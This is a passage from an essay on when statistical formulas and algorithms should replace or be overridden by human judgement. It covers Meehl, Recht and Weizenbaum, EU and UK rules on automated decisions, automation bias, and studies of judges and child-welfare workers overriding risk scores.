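All these gains come from simulations in which judges always follow the score. The researchers said that only a field trial could show what would happen in a real court. Their data are also more than a decade old. In experiments in 2026, Posner and Saran extended the comparison between people and machines from predicting behaviour to applying legal rules, and GPT-5 chose the legally correct state's law more often than federal judges did. Recht notes that language models can now process detailed health records too.

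### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of when to depart from a formula. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the table and predict that he will stay at home.

The broken leg is a good reason to overrule the table because it is rare, was not in the data behind the table, and has an obvious effect on whether he goes out. The Strategic Air Command officers who doubted their displays in 1980 had a similar reason. Many circumstances that experts treat as special are less decisive. A parole officer may think that a prisoner seems sincere, but the formula's past successes and failures already included many prisoners who seemed sincere.

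Suppose a colleague tries to improve on the table over 100 Fridays. If she always predicted that Glotz would go, she would be right 90 times. Instead, she correctly predicts four of his ten absences, when he is injured or ill, but wrongly predicts eight others, when he only looks tired. She is now right 90 + 4 − 8 = 86 times. If she had made exceptions only for injury and illness, she would have been right 94 times.

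For a yes-or-no prediction, overriding a formula improves accuracy only if the formula would have been wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. A more accurate formula leaves fewer errors for a person to correct. Meehl accepted that experts might notice things that a table missed, but he wanted someone to count how often they were right when they claimed that a case was different. If they were right less often than the table, he advised ignoring them.

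Whether officials use their exceptions well is a separate empirical question. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops ways to measure this.

### Recht's objection

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts the evidence that formulas usually outperform people in these comparisons, but he argues that the way the comparisons are set up largely determines the result. The possible outcomes must be few and known in advance, such as "reoffends" or "does not reoffend", the facts must be fixed and machine-readable, and only average scores count.

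Under those terms, Recht shows, the best prediction for a person depends only on how often people with the same record had the outcome. Take 100 parolees with identical records, 30 of whom will reoffend. A common way to score a prediction p is to square its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if he does not. Lower scores are better. Giving everyone the same p produces an average score of

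0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p².

This score is lowest, at 0.21, when p is 0.3, the group's actual rate. A psychiatrist who has only the same records might give half of the men a risk of 0.1 and the other half 0.5, depending on how he feels that day. If his feelings are unrelated to who reoffends, his average score is 0.25, so his individual estimates are less accurate than giving every man the group's rate.

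Recht calls this "metrical determinism". Once people have chosen the measure, finding the best decision is a mechanical problem, so it's no surprise that a machine solves it well. In *The Irrational Decision* (Recht, 2026), he traces such methods to wartime research and argues that only people can resolve questions that are fundamentally political or about values. Cho, a machine-learning researcher, writes in a favourable review that the book put into words a thought he had been unable to express (Cho (2026), in *The Irrational Decision by Recht [2026]*).

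Defenders of formulas can fairly reply that Recht's proof shows only that experts cannot beat the best possible formula, which uses the true rate for each group, when both have the same facts. It does not show that Burgess's simple count, or Dawes's random weights, should match trained professionals. In most of the studies that Grove and his colleagues collected, the experts knew more than the formula, and could have beaten it if their extra knowledge had been useful enough. The proof does not explain why they so often failed to beat a crude formula despite that advantage.

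Recht's complaint about averages is harder to assess. He points out that the person affected by a decision cares more about what happens to him than about the average outcome. But an average is made up of individuals, and each additional mistake happens to one of them. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill made a related point in 1952 against doctors who said that every patient was unique. He asked how a doctor could learn anything from treating earlier patients if that were true.

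When an average counts all mistakes equally, a formula that makes fewer of them does better, even if its mistakes are much worse or fall mostly on one group of people. The designers can give some mistakes more weight, but somebody has to decide how much. Recht's point about the measure applies to that decision, and the contest between formulas and people cannot settle it.

His warnings about using formulas apply whether or not formulas decide better than people. The people a formula describes may change faster than its owners update it. Technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades. Professionals who always defer to a formula may also lose the skill they need when it goes wrong.

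### Which decisions the evidence covers

The evidence for formulas is strongest when an office makes the same prediction many times, soon finds out whether it was right, and agrees on what counts as a mistake. Predicting who will fail to appear in court and predicting which borrowers will default both come close to meeting these conditions, although a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

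A prediction can also be only part of a decision. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail decisions because the law made them depend on a prediction. They warned against drawing the same conclusion about sentencing, where a judge must also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse. Doctors are in a similar position when they choose a treatment. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that psychologists have compared only how well doctors and formulas assess risk. This research does not show that patients would do better if doctors had to follow official guidelines.

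Recht's objection is strongest when the possible actions haven't been fixed in advance. A formula may predict better than a caseworker which tenants will lose their homes, but the caseworker may phone the landlord and learn that he would accept one month's rent. Grove's analysis doesn't cover actions like this call, because every study in it compared predictions. Meehl, too, thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions.

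Formulas have another advantage that doesn't depend on accuracy. A 2014 comment in *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* argues that risk formulas are more explicit and public than judges' reasoning, so citizens can control and improve them more easily. This advantage exists only if the government publishes its formulas, and Australia has not published the one that determines how much help unemployed people get.

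A formula can even help people who disagree about goals. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet that would more reliably stop an attacker, and civil-liberties and minority groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets. Dawes describes how the researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked policymakers what a bullet should do, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those criteria. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight the criteria, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

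Dominance ruled out the third bridge route, and it also cut the list of bullets to eight, regardless of anyone's views on policing. The choice among those eight depended on the weights.

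## Whether some decisions ought to be left to people

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist, rejected the assumption behind contests between people and formulas, that whoever decides better should decide. He saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent machines might become, but he wrote that, however intelligent they were, some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans". *The Limits of Computation* quotes his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), where he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements. They may get some of them right, he wrote, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

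Unlike Dreyfus, who had asked what computers can do, Weizenbaum was asking what people should let them do, so a formula's better record does not refute him. His view still has a drawback, because if people decide worse than the formula, somebody suffers for it.

### ELIZA

Between 1964 and 1966 Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. It searched what a person typed for keywords and used a script of rules to turn the sentence into a reply. The best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist who mostly repeats a patient's statements back. Weizenbaum chose this role because such a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world.

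People's reactions to ELIZA shocked Joseph Weizenbaum, as he explained in the introduction to Computer Power and Human Reason, reprinted in Computers and People (1976). His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after typing a few lines to it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording everyone's conversations with it overnight, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. Others believed that ELIZA had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language, although he had argued that no general solution was possible.

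Some psychiatrists thought the program could be developed into a form of automatic therapy. Kenneth Colby and his colleagues imagined one computer treating several hundred patients an hour, and described the human therapist as an "information processor and decision maker". Weizenbaum wondered what a psychiatrist who wrote this thought he was doing when he treated a patient.

In his article and book, Weizenbaum gave four arguments for keeping computers out of certain decisions. Some support a permanent ban and others only a temporary one, so they need to be considered separately.

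### Choosing and deciding

Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of the book, explains that Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is a calculation, which people can ultimately program. Choosing requires judgement and can take account of such things as emotions. On one reading, a person who only decides works out which option best meets criteria that somebody else has supplied, while a person who chooses also settles the criteria, using values she holds herself. The argument then has three premises:

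1. Some decisions require a choice of criteria as well as a calculation.
2. Only someone with values of her own can make that choice.
3. Computers have no values of their own.

It follows that people must make these decisions.

Suppose a judge can give a 19-year-old burglar anything from probation to four years in prison. She must decide whether deterring other burglars matters more than letting him keep his job. If the legislature had instead fixed the sentence at two years, it would already have made that decision for her. An officer also has to decide whether to bomb a bridge when doing so will probably kill twelve civilians.

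In psychotherapy, the patient makes most of the decisions. A program that helped a patient think about leaving her husband would not make that decision for her. The argument that some decisions ought to be left to people is therefore weakest in psychotherapy, the case that first troubled Weizenbaum.

The third premise is hard to establish because a judge also gets her criteria from others, including her parents, her teachers and her law school, much as a computer gets its criteria from its programmers or its training. Weizenbaum could reply that she can examine those criteria and reject them. A language model can also criticise the criteria in its instructions, so the dispute is again about whether the model cares about anything, which nobody knows how to test.

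In *Wisdom and Machines*, the political theorist Ian Angus (1979) admires Weizenbaum's book but complains that it describes the defects of calculation without saying what judgement is. He also quotes Weizenbaum's conclusion that, since nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" makes this much weaker than the claim that only humans should attempt certain acts of thought. If engineers learned to make a computer wise, this reason for keeping it out of the courts would no longer apply.

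### An alien intelligence

Weizenbaum doubted that a computer could ever understand some human concerns. People learn what matters by growing up among other people, and a computer would learn from a different kind of experience. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, concluded that a computer's intelligence must always be alien to human intelligence in "a certain range of human affairs". If nobody should judge or treat a person without understanding her life, then computers should not judge or treat people.

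This argument is strongest for psychotherapy. Weizenbaum thought a therapist must share the patient's experience of her troubles and understand them partly by recognising them in himself. A program has never lost anybody, so it cannot recognise grief in this way.

In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, John McCarthy (1976), the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gave the counterexample of people who can neither see nor hear but develop a view of the world much like everyone else's. These people still have human bodies and families, and they know that they will die. The example therefore shows only that understanding people does not require sight or hearing, and McCarthy needed to show more than that. Language models are a better example for him, since they have learned from an enormous amount of writing by people about their lives,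 though a critic can say that reading about grief is not the same as grieving.

In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Benjamin Kuipers (1976), then at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, agreed with part of the argument. He expected "an enormous cultural gulf" between people and any intelligent computer. Judges and psychiatrists need to share a good deal of culture with the people they deal with, so he thought a computer would be unsuitable for either job. He called this a technical judgement rather than a moral one. On his view, a hospital should turn down a computer therapist for the same reason it would turn down a therapist who did not speak the patient's language, and should reconsider if the gulf narrowed.

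Weizenbaum's argument would also disqualify many people from being judges. A judge who grew up rich may understand very little about the life of the homeless man she is sentencing. Knowing people personally can also make an official less fair, as it did when Dutch officials gave girls smaller student grants because they could sew.

Bruce Buchanan, another Stanford computer scientist, made a similar objection in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He took the book's basic premise to be that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, and replied that it is sometimes better to treat them as anonymous, as in voting.

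Weizenbaum accepted that a surgeon needs some psychological distance from the patient in order to operate. But he thought the surgeon should remember, at some level, that the patient is a whole person, and that nobody should ever encourage the patient to see himself as an object. An anonymous ballot meets this standard because voters do not come away thinking of themselves as numbers. Weizenbaum feared that computer therapy would encourage patients to see themselves as objects. This is partly a prediction, which researchers could check by asking patients.

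His remarks on bombing weaken the argument further. He described the bomber pilot as working at an enormous psychological distance from his victims, because he never sees their village or the burned children. The pilot has the human experience that a computer lacks, but it does not protect the villagers. This is a reason to object to fighting at such a distance, whether a person or a program picks the targets.

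### Programs that nobody understands

The systems that selected targets in Vietnam were one of Weizenbaum's examples when he wrote about responsibility. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, described how teams of programmers build such systems over many years, adding whatever makes them work. By the time anyone uses the system, most of the original programmers have left. His argument continues from there:

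1. No person or small group understands the finished program, so it makes decisions by rules and criteria that nobody knows.
2. Nobody can change it much either, because a substantial change will probably stop it working.
3. If nobody knows the basis of a decision, nobody can take responsibility for it or challenge it.
4. Responsibility therefore disappears, although the officials who use the system still believe that they are making policy.

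Weizenbaum did not object to every powerful program. Mathlab, for example, encoded more applied mathematics than many mathematicians knew, but it relied on explicit theories. If a user disputed its answer and had ruled out a programming error, he was disagreeing with a theory he could look up. Weizenbaum's father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine its human author and disagree with him. He could not do this with the Pentagon's systems, because they had no authors in this sense.

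The first step of the argument applies even better to neural networks than to the programs of 1972, since nobody chose the networks' weights. The second step applies less well, because a court that used a neural network to recommend sentences could have it retrained without anybody understanding how it worked.

Ronni Rosenberg developed the idea in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised. Rosenberg argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

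On this account, a burglar needs to know which facts lengthened his sentence, though he does not need to read the court's software. A military officer needs to know why software has marked a building as an enemy headquarters. A patient may need to know less about a therapy program, since doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work.

*The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum saying that people can understand even a huge system if it is a model of a robust theory. Buchanan wanted programs that could show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions. He also wanted managers to understand the programs and be willing to override them. The argument about incomprehensible systems would not apply to a computer judge that met these conditions, although Weizenbaum would still have objected to such a judge on other grounds.

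### Responsibility gaps

Kuipers wrote that until somebody works out what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, "a human is responsible for any act of a machine". The obvious person to hold responsible is whoever deploys the machine.

Robodebt partly supports him. Any official could have understood its income averaging, so responsibility can be lost even when the program is simple. The royal commission reported only years later, but it showed that people had made the important decisions.

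Learning machines may be a harder case. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for harm done by a machine whose behaviour its makers and users could neither predict nor control. People normally deserve blame only for what they could have foreseen and prevented. Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers had warned the army that it might behave unpredictably, its commander never ordered the attack, and nobody can meaningfully punish a weapon. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

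Maximilian Kiener argued in *AI and Responsibility* (2025) that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. Much depends on what "responsible" means. A government can decide in advance that the army will compensate victims and that the commander must explain every attack to an inquiry, but it cannot decide that he deserves blame. He does if he sent out a weapon he knew to be unreliable, but if he took every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody does, just as nobody may be to blame when the brakes fail on a well-maintained lorry.

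Making the deployer responsible also works better for a policy than for a single case. Suppose a justice minister approves sentencing software that gives 1 in 100 defendants a sentence that is far too long. If the courts sentence 5,000 people a year, she can expect 50 such mistakes, and she can defend or regret her decision to accept them. But she cannot explain to any of the 50 why he got his sentence, because she has never heard of him, whereas a human judge could at least try. Yet if human judges made the same mistake in 3 cases out of 100, 150 people a year would spend far too long in prison, even if the judges could explain each sentence well.

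John Danaher argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that a responsibility gap can be welcome, because when every option is terrible, leaving the choice to a machine may spare somebody heavy guilt. Weizenbaum would probably have compared this to the bomber pilot, whose distance from the village also spares him guilt. But an officer who expects to feel terrible about the deaths of twelve civilians has a reason to look for another way to destroy the bridge.

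### Moral conflicts as technical problems

Weizenbaum's broadest complaint was that people had come to confuse reason with logic, and therefore treated real conflicts, such as those between races or between governments and citizens, as puzzles or failures of communication. He thought that some human interests and values have no common measure. Somebody has to lose in a conflict of this kind, and treating it as a technical problem with a correct solution hides who loses.

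Lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, retell one of the book's examples. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think a moral objection was enough, so they proposed using landmines on a large scale instead. By offering a substitute, they accepted the military's question of how to fight and dropped their own question of whether to do such things to people.

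Courts and clinics can make the same substitution. Software that predicts whether a burglar will reoffend replaces an argument about the purpose of punishment with a forecast. A therapy program might lower a patient's score on an anxiety questionnaire when she needs to leave the job that is making her ill. But judges and therapists can make this substitution without computers, and Weizenbaum wrote that people had begun to remake the world in the computer's image long before electronic computers existed. His complaint is therefore about how people pose a question, and it does not show that a person must decide every case.

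McCarthy thought Weizenbaum was wrong to blame rationality. If the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, he wrote, people should criticise the assumptions. This is good advice when the assumption is a factual mistake, such as an inflated body count. It helps less when two groups want different things, because neither has made a mistake to correct.

### "An Unreasonable Book"

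McCarthy published his review of the book under this title. In a draft of the review, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made his position hard to identify. Decades later, the historian Philipp Sarasin reread the German edition and similarly called its argument sweeping and contradictory (Sarasin, 2022).

In his book, Weizenbaum called some research obscene, including coupling an animal's brain to a computer and using computers in place of "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". McCarthy asked him to define obscenity so that a graduate student could be sure of avoiding it. He worried that such condemnations would lead people to look for ways to prevent the research, and warned in his published review that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites authoritarian abuse.

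Weizenbaum replied that people should discuss dangerous views rather than suppress them, and that nobody needed experts or priests to tell them what was right. This shows that he didn't want to be a censor, but it doesn't give the student a definition. Buchanan noticed the same gap. Weizenbaum wanted scientists to refuse work when an "inner voice" told them it was wrong, but nobody else can hear that voice, and knowing that a scientist has consulted it may not make the public feel any safer.

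McCarthy and Weizenbaum had already quarrelled about judges. McCarthy had once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and Weizenbaum found the question obscene. In his review McCarthy stood by the question, but he added that people might be able to tell the computer only eventually, and that he was thinking especially of things one person can reliably teach another. The second qualification is a large concession, because Kant thought that one person cannot teach another judgement by instruction. McCarthy's claim is therefore safest for the part of a judge's knowledge that was least in dispute.

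### The benefits a ban would forgo

Colby had suggested automatic therapy because hospitals were short of therapists. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of booths, like large telephone booths, where people could talk to a computer therapist for a few dollars. If a region has 1,000 people who need therapy and enough therapists for 300, banning computer therapy leaves the other 700 with neither a human therapist nor a computer one.

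McCarthy proposed testing computer psychiatry as doctors test any treatment, for whether it works and for side effects, although in 1976 he thought work on such a program was premature. Researchers at Dartmouth College have since run this kind of trial on a therapy chatbot. In results published in 2025, people who used the chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. That comparison is the relevant one for the 700, but it cannot show that the chatbot is as good as a therapist.

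Weizenbaum would not have accepted a clinical trial as decisive. He pointed out that cutting into a patient's brain "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm it does in the process. McCarthy answered that an operation which destroys part of someone's personality is not a cure, so they disagreed only about whether to call the surgery a cure. Their real disagreement was over a harm that no clinical trial measures. Weizenbaum believed that computer therapy would change what people think a human being is, and that this would do ruinous damage to human culture.

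That belief is difficult to test, but it has some basis. Even people who know the technology best now form attachments like that of Weizenbaum's secretary. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* reports that OpenAI's head of safety described having an emotional, personal conversation with the company's chatbot. Still, anyone who asks 700 people to go without treatment for the sake of human culture should offer them better evidence than Weizenbaum had.

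The drawback of leaving decisions to people is clearer in criminal justice. In the New York bail simulations, following a risk score kept 11 more defendants in every 100 out of jail without more of them missing court. If those estimates are right, a court that refused on principle to use scores would jail those 11 defendants for that reason alone.

### A moral right to a human decision

A ban applies to everyone, including people who would prefer that a machine decide. Some scholars have considered a narrower protection, a moral right to have a person decide one's case, which people might be able to give up. European law already contains a related but limited legal right.

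In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson made the best argument for leaving some decisions to people, which is that in a democracy those who judge others should themselves be open to judgement. A judge may one day be a defendant, but software never will be. The argument does not depend on accuracy, and it keeps part of Weizenbaum's idea of shared experience without requiring the judge to understand the defendant particularly well.

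Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejected the general right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) because human decisions can also be mistaken, biased and hard to explain. He preferred a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In the sentencing example, if judges make 150 serious mistakes a year and the software makes 50, giving everyone a human judge would mean that 100 more people each year receive sentences that are far too long.

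Letting defendants choose between a judge and the automated system would avoid forcing judges on those 100 people. But defendants would pick whichever they expected to be more lenient, and those with good lawyers would guess best.

A right that people can give up suits psychotherapy better. A patient can try the program and ask for a therapist if she dislikes it. But with therapists for only 300 patients in 1,000, many people will choose the program only because they cannot bear to wait.

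People who are bombed cannot give up a right or insist on it, because nobody consults them. Their only possible protection is a duty on the army to have a person approve each attack. An officer who approves a list of targets at twenty seconds each fulfils that duty only formally.

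## Whether a human reviewer restores judgement

Lawmakers usually respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight, in which a person monitors, reviews or can stop a system's decisions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals on human oversight. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Many of the restrictions follow the European Union's data protection law.

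### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of that law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan or a benefit would normally count. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

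If "solely" is read literally, a bank could avoid the article by having a clerk click "confirm". European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2018 guidance, which requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant information. As Green notes, the guidance also warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often.

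*Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes April 2023 rulings in which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated several processes at the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola as automated decisions. These included assigning rides, calculating fraud scores and deactivating drivers' accounts. Uber had argued that its staff reviewed the deactivations, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic.

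In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a credit score is itself an automated decision when a person later uses it to decide on a loan. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a large credit-scoring company. When she asked how her score had been calculated, SCHUFA described the method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the score was calculated.

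Article 22 therefore still applies to a score when a bank employee types "refused". The court did not define "strongly" as a percentage. If loan officers look into the circumstances of 100 applicants with low scores, the bank can argue that its staff decide if they approve 30 of them, but probably not if they approve only one.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which organisations may fully automate decisions. Under the proposal, a company could fully automate a decision about a contract even if a person could have made it.

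### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of systems. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the provision on human oversight, the company that supplies such a system must make it possible for the people overseeing it to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
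- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override its output
- interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button.

If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law may exempt the police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires the organisation using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

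All five abilities in Article 14 concern the software. A reviewer could have them all and still know nothing about the applicant beyond what is on the screen. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a related criticism, that the Act focuses too much on suppliers and so neglects how design and working conditions lead people to rely on a system too much.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

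### The United Kingdom's changes

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes them as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now fully automate most kinds of significant decision, provided it tells people about them, lets them make representations and contest the result, and has a person intervene if they ask. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

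Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it allows a minister to specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local-government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that human review should be timely, meaningful and competent.

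A looser test applies to the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. A decision would apparently fall outside that definition if an officer could have looked at the case but never did.

### Automation bias

These rules assume that a reviewer with the power to disagree will use it well. One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to believe a computer or follow its advice without enough independent checking. It causes errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when she follows the system despite evidence that it is wrong.

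*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) mentions two reasons why reviewers may follow the computer. They may lack the time, context or skills to decide the case themselves, or they may want to reduce their own responsibility. Reviewers may therefore follow the computer without trusting it.

The usual remedies for automation bias help less than one might hope. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. In other experiments, explaining an algorithm's output made people trust the algorithm more, even when it was wrong. London police who were supposed to check a facial recognition system's matches judged them correct three times as often as they actually were correct.

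People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they ignore a useful system because they have seen it fail or dislike losing control. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks where there is a fact to discover, such as flying an aircraft or diagnosing a fault, and aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where even a good system is often wrong. Telling reviewers to disagree more often would help with automation bias but make aversion worse.

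### False security and blame

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm as well as be ineffective. If reviewers cannot reliably correct a system, requiring them makes a bad system look safe, and officials adopt software they would otherwise have had to improve or reject.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about the score's errors and relied on judges' discretion to correct them. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and that if it may, the court should have examined its quality more closely. This is a fair criticism of the court's reasoning, but it does not show that oversight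 is always contradictory. A judge can let a score change some sentences and reject it in others, though it takes evidence to establish whether judges reject it in the right cases.

Oversight also affects who takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the people who supervise automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the system and its makers, because the nearest human takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Much of the discussion afterwards was about their mistakes.

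After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the companies behind the software blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who said that "what failed was a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers did investigate badly, but the chief had chosen to give them that system.

The risk of blame can also make reviewers more likely to agree with the software. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability if the released defendant does something terrible. A judge who overrules the recommendation does not have this protection.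 Agreeing with the software can therefore often protect a reviewer from the kind of blame that Elish's operator takes for a system's failures.

### Judges who override bail recommendations

The bail simulations by Kleinberg and his colleagues compared a score with judges working alone, whereas Angelova and colleagues studied judges who already had a score and could overrule it. Their data came from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States and began in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The software predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime, and recommended release or detention. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of those outcomes.

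The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court or get arrested again. If only 12 of the 80 defendants the algorithm ranked safest would have done so, the judge's overrides have added two cases of misconduct. Because the number of releases is the same, the comparison does not penalise a judge for being lenient.

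As in the New York study, the researchers had to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They based their estimates on similar defendants whom other judges had released, since judges received cases more or less at random.

On average, overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than random overrides would have. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

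The better and worse judges had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, and they overrode the algorithm about equally often. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how the two groups used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges attached far more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

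These results count against giving every judge the same freedom to override, at least for predictions of misconduct. They also show that an average can hide people who improve on a system. Counting overrides would not distinguish the judges who improved on the software from those who did not, because both groups disagreed with it equally often.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

De-Arteaga and colleagues found more encouraging results in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, workers on the county's child-protection hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a call. The score estimates the risk that the child will later enter care or be the subject of another call. If the estimated risk of entering care is high enough, the software labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

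The county later discovered a fault that had fed wrong information into the score. Most of the resulting errors were small, but some were large. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen, using 11,802 reports from before and after the score's introduction.

Workers found children in need whose displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, and for 15 per cent of the others.

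The reviewers were less good at noticing when a score was too high, except at the very top of the scale. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

Workers who ignored the score might have produced the same pattern, since they learn a lot about a child's risk from the call itself. But the score did influence them. After the county introduced it, they investigated 71 per cent of the highest-risk calls, up from 58 per cent, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent.

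The researchers credit several features of the job. Workers heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had time to do this and had learned the job before the score existed. New workers who have always had a score may be less able to manage without it. The study analysed past events, not a planned experiment, so it cannot separate the effects of these features.

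### A field experiment in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports an experiment with a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, a computer randomly divided 4,681 children by household into two groups. The teams deciding whether to investigate could see a score for the child's risk of entering care within two years for about half of the households, but not for the rest. Each team had about five members, who discussed a case until they agreed. They did not have to consult the score, but did so in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could.

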